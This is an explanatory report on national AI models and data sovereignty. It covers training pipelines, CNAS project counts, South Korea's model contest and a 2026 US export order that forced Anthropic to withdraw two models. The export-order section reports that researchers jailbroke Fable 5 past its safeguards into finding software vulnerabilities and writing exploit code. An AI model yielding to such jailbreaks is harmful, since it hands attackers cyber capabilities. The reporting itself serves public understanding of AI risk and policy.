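# National and regional AI models, and who controls their training data

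## What are national AI models and data sovereignty?

A national model is an AI model that a government, or several governments together, builds or pays for so that the country controls it. Switzerland's public universities built one called Apertus, and South Korea is funding several groups of companies and researchers to build its own. These models are part of a wider policy aim called sovereign AI, which means control of the computing power, models and data that a country's use of AI depends on. Data sovereignty is a state's or community's claim to decide how others use data about it or from it, wherever that data is stored.

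The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and their companies have made virtually all of the top-ranked models. These figures come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 184 government-backed projects in other countries by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most other countries are customers, and they worry about what a supplier or its government could do to them.

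### How a language model is made, and who can interfere

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Apertus is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the model.

The team started with text from web pages in 1,811 languages, which others had already collected in bulk. It filtered out toxic material and personal information, and dropped pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Owners opt out in a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. The team also applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web. A foreign publisher can refuse at this step or ask for money. But robots.txt is only a request that crawlers can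 ignore, so its force depends on the law and on the developer's willingness to comply.

The next step is pretraining, which is what the supercomputers are for. The model starts as a set of random numbers, called weights. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens this way. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, and training used up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation.

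A foreign government can block a country's access to AI chips. Kazakhstan waited a long time for the chips for its first supercomputer because of American export controls (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). If a country rents its computing from a foreign cloud company, that company can also raise the price, suspend the account, or be ordered to hand over the data on its machines.

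A pretrained model can continue text but is poor at answering questions. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, chosen set of data, turns it into an assistant. For Apertus, this set covered 149 languages. Recent improvements in AI increasingly come from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert assessment. Fine-tuning also costs far less than pretraining, which is why most countries with a model project start by fine-tuning somebody else's base model. The developer of that base model sets the licence and usually withholds the training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from fully open ones like Apertus, which also include the data pipeline and training code. A government that has only the weights can test how a model behaves but cannot check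 what data it was trained on.

The last stage is serving the model, where the difference in power is widest. If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through an online interface (an API), every question goes to the developer's machines. The developer can charge for each question, keep a record of it, change the model without notice, or cut the customer off. Its government can also order it to cut customers off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an American directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the controls were lifted. If the customer has the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer cannot shut the model off, though it can still withhold the next version. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) adds that a model that starts out independent can gradually become dependent through updates and links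 to outside services, so keeping control requires people who continue to test and retrain it.

### Three layers, seldom under one owner

CNAS sorts national projects into three layers: infrastructure (chips, data centres and access to them), models, and data. Other authors add energy, applications, talent or regulation, but the first three are enough to show that a country usually owns one layer and buys the rest.

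Noetra is a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories. The models will be Japanese, as will much of the factory data, which few others could assemble. But the planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 GPUs from Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, so the US government will still have a say in whether Japan can expand or replace it. Even Apertus was trained with code that the Swiss team adapted from Nvidia's. CNAS similarly points out that a government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies still depends on American chips.

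Singh and Sengupta try to put this into mathematics. They score a country from 0 to 1 on its control of data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N, the embedding of local languages and values), and define sovereignty as a weighted sum of the four. Control of models follows the rule

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where x is spending on models, a is how much each unit of money achieves, and θ is the extra that comes from having data and compute together. They conclude that if either data or compute lags, control of models is hard to achieve. The formula is kinder than their conclusion. With enough spending, M approaches 1 even when D and C are both zero. The weighted sum has a similar flaw, because good data makes up for missing chips in the score, and it would not in a data centre. For a country worried about being cut off, the weakest layer is a better guide than the average.

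### Owning, or being able to leave

Nvidia did much to popularise the term "sovereign AI". In February 2024 it defined sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks", a definition quoted in DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024).

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereignty more loosely, as a range of strategies that give a country more room to decide for itself about AI, well short of self-sufficiency. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) goes furthest in this direction, defining sovereignty as the capacity "to choose – and, if necessary, reconfigure – one's dependencies".

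A country that runs foreign models in foreign-owned data centres has no sovereign AI by Nvidia's definition, but it may have a fair amount by Stanford's if it could switch to other providers. Malaysia is close to a pure example of sovereignty in Stanford's sense. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, observes that it hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba so that it can switch, which exposes machines on its soil to both American and Chinese law. The European Union has taken the opposite approach with a proposed law that would restrict foreign cloud companies from sensitive work, but would also raise costs and sacrifice some capability in the near term.

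No country fully owns every part of the technology behind its AI. Even the United States relies on chips from Taiwan. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), reports that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing, China 15 per cent and all other countries the remaining 10 per cent. They argue that a country which shuts out the best systems in the name of sovereignty ends up weaker. South Korea's lead strategist nonetheless wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part in foreign hands, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026).

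Stanford HAI concedes that the softer kind of sovereignty, the ability to leave a vendor, may also give a false sense of security, because vendors keep their leverage. Being able to leave helps only if a country has somewhere to go and can afford the move. The softer definition is still more useful for most countries, since they cannot achieve the harder one, but a government that adopts it should be able to name a replacement supplier and say how long the switch would take. This is fairly easy for models, because their weights can be downloaded, but hardly any country could do it for advanced chips.

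Researchers also disagree about whether regulation counts. Stanford HAI includes France and Brazil, which are building up their capacity to oversee AI, among the countries pursuing sovereignty. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes regulation that comes without investment in technology.

The motives are less disputed. Tanner and colleagues list security, economic gain, fit with local language, law and norms, and influence over international rules. CNAS lists the first three and adds autonomy, though autonomy is nearly the same as the sovereignty it is meant to explain. Much of the security motive concerns the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets US authorities compel American companies to produce data they hold abroad. A Canadian government paper warned about this kind of foreign legal reach in November 2025. Economic hopes vary by country, and Chatham House notes that Japan's relate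 to its shrinking workforce.

The wish for a model that fits a country's language and culture is often an innocent motive for building one, but cultural fit can also mean agreement with the government. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which is not the South Korean government's position, and the answer spurred Korean efforts to build domestic models.

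Governments rarely name prestige as a motive and speak of leadership instead. Yew and colleagues interpret Canada's spending on computing partly as a signal that it belongs among the serious countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats soft power as Singapore's main motive.

These aims call for different approaches. A government that mainly wants good service in its own language can get it by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model, but doing so does almost nothing for a government that fears a chip embargo. The aims can also conflict. Strict rules on keeping data in the country may strengthen a regulator but cut researchers off from foreign colleagues.

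### Three claims inside "data sovereignty"

"Data sovereignty" can refer to where data is stored, who may lawfully use it, or whether the community it came from has a say. A country can have sovereignty in any one of these senses without having it in the others.

Data localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Singh and Sengupta point out that these laws do not necessarily stop a foreign company from accessing and managing that data. American authorities can also order an American company to hand over files it stores on a server in Frankfurt. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to compensate European customers if the companies disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret such promises as an admission that the data is still exposed to such orders.

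Copyright, privacy law, contracts and licences determine how data can lawfully be used. A novel on a public website may have copies on servers in dozens of countries, so a rule about where data is stored does not help its author. The author's control depends on whether developers need permission to train on the novel. Iceland traded Icelandic data to OpenAI in return for access, in a partnership meant to help preserve the language. This gave up some sovereignty over where the data is held, but Iceland was exercising its sovereignty by deciding who could use it.

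Whether Icelandic speakers had a say is a separate question, and for Indigenous peoples it is often the main one. Since 1998, First Nations in Canada have asserted ownership, control, access and possession of data about themselves, known as the OCAP principles. Yew and colleagues stress that First Nations asserted these principles against the federal government. Māori initiatives in New Zealand speak similarly of guardianship and community consent. A government that invokes data sovereignty against Silicon Valley companies can therefore face the same claim from its own citizens. A state could, for example, lawfully license a national archive's recordings of a minority language to a domestic company for training. The data would never leave the country, but the speakers may have had no say in how it was used.

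### Sovereignty as a product

Companies noticed the demand early. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told audiences in November 2023 that every country needed to build sovereign AI, and sovereign AI now reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of the company's revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, Nvidia was leading or supporting "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds, and OpenAI offers governments localised access to its models.

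Critics call much of this "sovereignty washing". Song and colleagues write that such packages simulate autonomy while deepening dependence. Switching from Nvidia to a rival requires rewriting a great deal of code, and OpenAI's customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Yew and colleagues compare the sellers, some of which now brand their cloud services as European, to the American and European oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the last century. Those companies took the names of their host countries and spoke of partnership while keeping control of the business. Yew and colleagues quote a scholar who says that the Iraq Petroleum Company was Iraqi only in the location of its oil. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to take a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. It fits best where the customer also supplies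 land, electricity and data.

The American government has made the sellers' case most plainly. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments in February 2026 that they could buy American technology now and have sovereign AI "within your borders, under your control" while their own companies caught up, as *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* recounts. This claim has some merit. Meinhardt and colleagues, who are mostly critical, accept that the products meet real needs, because they keep government records in the country and have given some local developers their first access to GPUs. Some arrangements also shift some of the control away from the seller. One of Microsoft's lets customers hold the encryption keys, and in France the defence company Thales has majority ownership of a cloud service built on Google's technology, which is meant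 to put the data beyond American legal demands.

Their institute at Stanford has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which is a reason to read the favourable half of that verdict with care and perhaps to give the critical half more weight. They also worked from public announcements, so they can describe what the companies offer better than how much control any government has gained. Still, the products differ in what the customer keeps if the seller withdraws. A country that has bought its GPUs and downloaded open weights can go on running both, at least until the chips need replacing, while one that has bought access to ChatGPT has only the rights in its contract.

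## How many countries are building their own models, and how?

By the middle of 2026, 67 countries had at least one government-backed sovereign AI project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the total at 184 projects, up from one in January 2023, with 41 added in the first half of 2026. Only 32 per cent of the projects are models, while 59 per cent are infrastructure and 9 per cent are data. Among projects from the first half of 2026, the infrastructure share rises to 80 per cent, made up of data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give local users time on chips.

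Two in five of these countries back only one project, while ten countries account for nearly 40 per cent of all projects. India has the most, with 11. CNAS lists Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes in all three of computing, models and data. Investment is even more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, though CNAS's figure includes statements of intent as well as signed contracts.

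### What CNAS counts

To be included in the index, a project must treat AI as a national asset. It also needs an official document behind it, such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding, and a material contribution from the state, which can be money, land or computing time. Where the budget is public, the state must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS excludes the United States and China, private projects without government support, and contracts that only buy access to a commercial AI service, such as a ministry's ChatGPT subscription.

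An entry in the CNAS count can be much larger or smaller than a national model. OpenEuroLLM, an effort across the European Union, is one entry, and so is a single model that SK Telecom built for a South Korean contest with several entrants. CNAS also includes projects for which no one has issued a tender yet. It labels these "announced" and warns that they may run late or never happen, so its total of 184 is a count of commitments rather than working systems.

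The share of models trained from scratch is uncertain. CNAS puts it at about 40 per cent, a record, and writes that the number of such models has roughly doubled every year. But its index lists 21 from-scratch projects among about 63 model projects, which is a third. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, reports data from January 2026 in which 17 of 50 model projects started from scratch and another four combined from-scratch training with a foreign base, for a total of 21, or 42 per cent. If the definitions match, the number of from-scratch projects did not grow in the first half of 2026 and their share fell.

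The other projects mostly adapt foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of the foreign bases are American. Among the 25 projects that disclose a base, 14 use Meta's Llama. Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral tie for second place. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and most have done so since the start of 2025. By contrast, Chavez found no new project built on Mistral's models in 2025 after Poland announced one in February, as European governments turned to training from scratch.

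### Four ways to get a model

A developer that trains from scratch starts with random weights and does all the pretraining itself. The country ends up with the weights, a full record of the data and a team with the experience to train another model. The chips still come from abroad, as does much of the training text. Apertus is the clearest example of this approach. The Swiss canton of Ticino has fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it beats one of Meta's Llama models at this task, although Apertus is well below the frontier in general.

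Two Indian organisations have trained models from scratch. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained models of 30 billion and 105 billion weights on GPUs provided by a government programme. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, made Param2, which has 17 billion weights and covers 22 Indian languages. Both organisations showed their models at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. About two-thirds of from-scratch national models have fewer than 70 billion weights, as do two of these three Indian models. By comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

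In continued pretraining, the developer starts with a foreign open-weight model instead of random weights and trains it further to predict the next token, using a large body of local text. The developer usually mixes in some text like the original training data, because a model trained only on Thai for long enough gets worse at English and mathematics. Fine-tuning follows as usual. Starting with an existing model saves most of the cost, but the country inherits whatever was in the original training data, and generally the original model's licence too.

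Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, shows that a project can switch from one base model to another. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023. Later versions used Llama and then Gemma, and in November 2025 AI Singapore released one with 32 billion weights built on Qwen. Indonesian companies have built their own model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION. Chavez's timeline shows SEA-LION as a Qwen project from late 2023, apparently because it dates every project by its launch. The move to Chinese base models is therefore even more recent than the timeline suggests.

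Light fine-tuning uses far less data, often thousands of example questions with good answers. It changes how a model responds (its tone, format, refusals and length of reasoning) much more than what it knows. In September 2025, a university and the company G42 in the United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning model they had fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5. The Emirates had announced Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American companies, only months earlier.

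Kazakhstan's AlemLLM is harder to classify. With 247 billion weights, it is one of the larger national models, but the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support, and the base was reportedly a proprietary Chinese model. A country that adapts Llama can download the same file as everyone else and compare its own version with the original. Kazakhstan probably needs 01.AI's help to upgrade AlemLLM.

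The remaining option is to buy a private deployment, in which a foreign company installs its cloud or models on machines inside the country. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion cloud from the American company Oracle, with more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, for its own departments and regulated industries. CNAS counts it as infrastructure because the state pays for AI capacity on its own soil. The data stays in the emirate, but Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* points out that with these products, American companies keep control of the underlying technology, its operation and the timing of updates.

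Governments that make a model tend to release it openly. Of the 50 model projects that Chavez examined, 43 had published their weights or promised to, 26 of them under permissive licences. Only three were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has debated what "from scratch" means more thoroughly than any other country, because it tied public funding to the definition. In June 2025 the government launched a contest to build an independent model that performs at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

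*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes how the Korean contest worked. Fifteen groups applied and the government chose five, led by the internet company Naver, LG's AI laboratory, the mobile operator SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Judges would eliminate teams about every six months and give their resources to those that remained. For the opening round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, most of which went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. The contest's total budget was about $350 million.

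SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens over 73 days, using up to 1,536 GPUs.

The teams presented their models at the end of December 2025. On 1 January, Ko, the chief executive of another Korean AI company, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale signals between layers, and found a similarity of 96.8 per cent in places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. This was weak evidence because LayerNorm weights usually start from the same value and stay mostly positive, so they can look very similar even in unrelated models.

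Upstage answered the next day in front of about 70 officials and industry figures, while some 2,000 people watched online. Upstage's chief executive showed the training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), Digital Today reported. These records are much better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because a model that starts from random numbers predicts text very badly at first and improves along a recognisable curve, while a copied model predicts well from the beginning. The dispute ended there, and Upstage stayed in.

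Naver did not. Its model processed images and sound through encoders, separate networks that turn a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can use. These encoders came from Alibaba's Qwen, with their weights unchanged. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. But it sent this explanation after the evaluation had begun, and The Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry disregarded it for that reason.

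The ministry set out its standard when it announced the results on 15 January 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), a team could use open-source tools, but it had to develop the architecture, data and learning process itself and train the whole model from newly initialised weights. The model also had to be free of outside licensing constraints. Naver's encoders carried no such constraints, so Naver failed only because of where the encoders' weights came from. Critics had argued, as Digital Today put it, that even if an encoder is just a model's eyes and ears, its weights are another model's intelligence.

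Naver had some grounds to complain. Kan and colleagues write that the rules were unclear at the start, and that the government settled the question about encoders only after the teams had submitted their work. Naver still accepted the decision and declined to reapply. NC AI, which had the lowest score, was also eliminated. That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry held an extra selection and admitted Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

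Motif then built the strongest model in the contest, but the judges eliminated it in the ministry's decision of 18 August 2026, as reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, and first among models from outside the United States and China. The table combines the index scores from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) with the contest totals discussed in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (Lee Seung-hyun, 2026).

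| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis score | Contest total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The weighting explains the result. The Artificial Analysis score counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage shrank to about two and a half. A Korean government test was worth another 15. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points, including 15 for a team's wider effect on the country and its plans to contribute (Seo, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*). Users awarded up to 25. Motif came last with both the experts and the users.

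In its defence, the ministry said Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable. Those are fair criteria if the aim is a model that Korean industry will adopt. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage had tied its model to the web portal Daum and to a Korean chip company. But Kan and colleagues point out that the users knew whose model they were testing, which may have helped the better-known companies. They also heard that the experts worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, which is an odd objection because the contest required entrants to publish it.

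Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the tests. Ahn (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and that the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation. Motif lodged an objection anyway, and the agency in charge rejected it in September, as Kim (2026) reports in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각*.

The three remaining teams are in the final round, and the ministry expects to name two winners in February 2027, though the prize may be worth less by then. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government came to doubt its 95 per cent target, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast the leaders were moving. The government now hopes to bring the contest's models closer to the best open-weight ones, and it will start a separate frontier programme in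 March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. One Korean professor asked why companies or ministries would use the contest's winning models if the frontier programme succeeds.

### When is a model on foreign weights still national?

After its disqualification, Naver announced in July 2026 that it was moving its HyperCLOVA X models to a new base, Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. In September the South Korean ministry that had disqualified Naver's model as not independent chose a group led by Naver to build a model for cybersecurity. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the group will have up to 256 state-supplied GPUs and about 830 terabytes of data, some of it from operators of critical national infrastructure.

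Under the ministry's contest rule, a model is independent if Korean engineers trained every weight. Nobody abroad can attach conditions to such a model, and its makers know what data went into it. The rule is also fairly easy to check, as Upstage's logs showed. Yet it disqualified Naver over a replaceable part, and it doesn't cover the Nvidia chips that the Korean entrants used for training.

CNAS finds that most governments care less about building a model themselves than about being able to run, change and govern it at home, without depending on a foreign company's interface or licence terms. By that standard, a model derived from Llama or Qwen can count as national if its licence is permissive enough. But a government that meets this standard may still be unable to produce the next version, and a model that nobody can update will be out of date within a year or two.

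Judging by SEA-LION, a more useful test is whether the country could switch to a different base model. AI Singapore has done so several times, each time keeping its collection of Southeast Asian text, its tests and its staff, which are arguably the national part of the model. AlemLLM would probably fail this test despite its size, because so much of the expertise was 01.AI's. Even Singapore can switch only while others keep publishing good open weights, and Chavez notes that Meta has withheld a new model on safety grounds and that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach. If the supply of good open weights stopped, Singapore might be unable to make a successor to SEA-LION, and it is unclear whether SEA-LION would still count as a national model.

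## Can a country be cut off from foreign AI models?

A government can also block other countries' access to models made by its own companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that evening, including Americans, and began restoring access before the end of the month.

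### From release to reversal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release on 9 June, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

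Amazon took its findings to the administration on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m. In the order, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence for any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

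The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on giving more of its American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model, even without the licence requirement.

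In the same month, OpenAI held back a model without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The preview went to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). All were based in the United States, though their overseas employees could also use the models, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

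### Why the order reached people inside the United States

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The order therefore covered a Canadian at Anthropic on a work visa but not a Canadian colleague with a green card. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

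The order took effect immediately, with criminal penalties for breaking it, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service typically collects a customer's email address and approximate location, but not proof of nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a commercial VPN easily disguises the location. Even accurate location data would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Texas. Many companies also build a model into their internal tools, so a foreign employee's question can reach Anthropic through an American firm's account.

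The later exemptions avoided this problem by naming organisations and including their foreign employees. With more notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked its business customers in a similar way and kept serving Americans. A future cut-off that affected only foreigners would be worse for other countries, because it would meet less resistance in Washington. In June, American companies lost the models too and had their own reasons to want them back.

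It is doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not go far enough. Users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, but the Harvard essay responds persuasively that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the deemed-export rule still excludes software in the form that computers run.

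Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use.

These doubts don't help a foreign customer much, because Anthropic complied within five hours and OpenAI complied with a request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know it has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

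### Was there an emergency?

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official speaking to FOX Business referred to the company's "recklessness".

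Anthropic tested the claim by giving other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. If Kimi can do this work, blocking British access to Fable 5 does not keep the capability from China.

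But the tests cover only one jailbreak. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one, which would give access to a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, so the government's general worry was reasonable. The government's evidence for acting within hours looks much weaker. Kessler testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, carried out such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, including those in place before the order.

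Some people suspected that the government imposed the export controls because of a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had blacklisted it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the episode partly to personality clashes and partly to a government struggling to keep up with the technology. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

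### What politicians said, and what they had already funded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). A European Commission spokesman said the same day that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

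Nolan (2026) collected politicians' reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

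Britain also asked for an exemption, but a source told reporters there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The ban applied to Britain even though its AI Security Institute had been one of the few organisations to test both models before their release.

Governments had already announced the money they pointed to in June when the cut-off happened, so it was not a response. The EU proposed its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, and Canada launched its $2.3 billion AI strategy the next day. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a British minister cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of this, £500 million was for a fund that the Lords had already debated on 1 June. The other £1.1 billion was for a hardware plan launched at London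 Tech Week, which ended before Fable 5 became unavailable in the early hours of Saturday, British time.

In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to get back to him. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026), a House of Commons committee warned three weeks later that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", and called for an overall plan. South Korea's much larger frontier programme was a response more to the pace of the leading models than to the risk of losing access.

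### Who would lose what

The June order affected people who used a model through Anthropic's online service or through a cloud company. Other arrangements would fail differently.

| What a country has | What a foreign order can stop at once | What the country may lose later |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to a foreign model | The model, within hours | Access to newer models |
| Downloaded open weights on its own machines | Nothing | New versions, if developers stop publishing them |
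| Its own model on foreign chips that it owns | Nothing | Extra and replacement chips, and with them larger models |
| Any model on rented foreign servers | The servers, until it moves the weights elsewhere | The option of renting there again |

Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself, and that it is much less certain whether they cover remote access. But remote access is easier to cut off in practice, since a company can end it in an evening, while nobody can recall weights already copied to machines abroad. The export regulations also exempt widely distributed software, so an order like Lutnick's probably could not cover published open weights.

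Chips are easier to control than either. The department had previously used the same kind of letter to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a chip embargo takes effect slowly. Switzerland could have kept using Apertus in June and would have had years to prepare before its hardware wore out. A company that used Fable 5 had only hours to prepare, but it could switch to another model the next morning.

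### Does this prove the need for national models?

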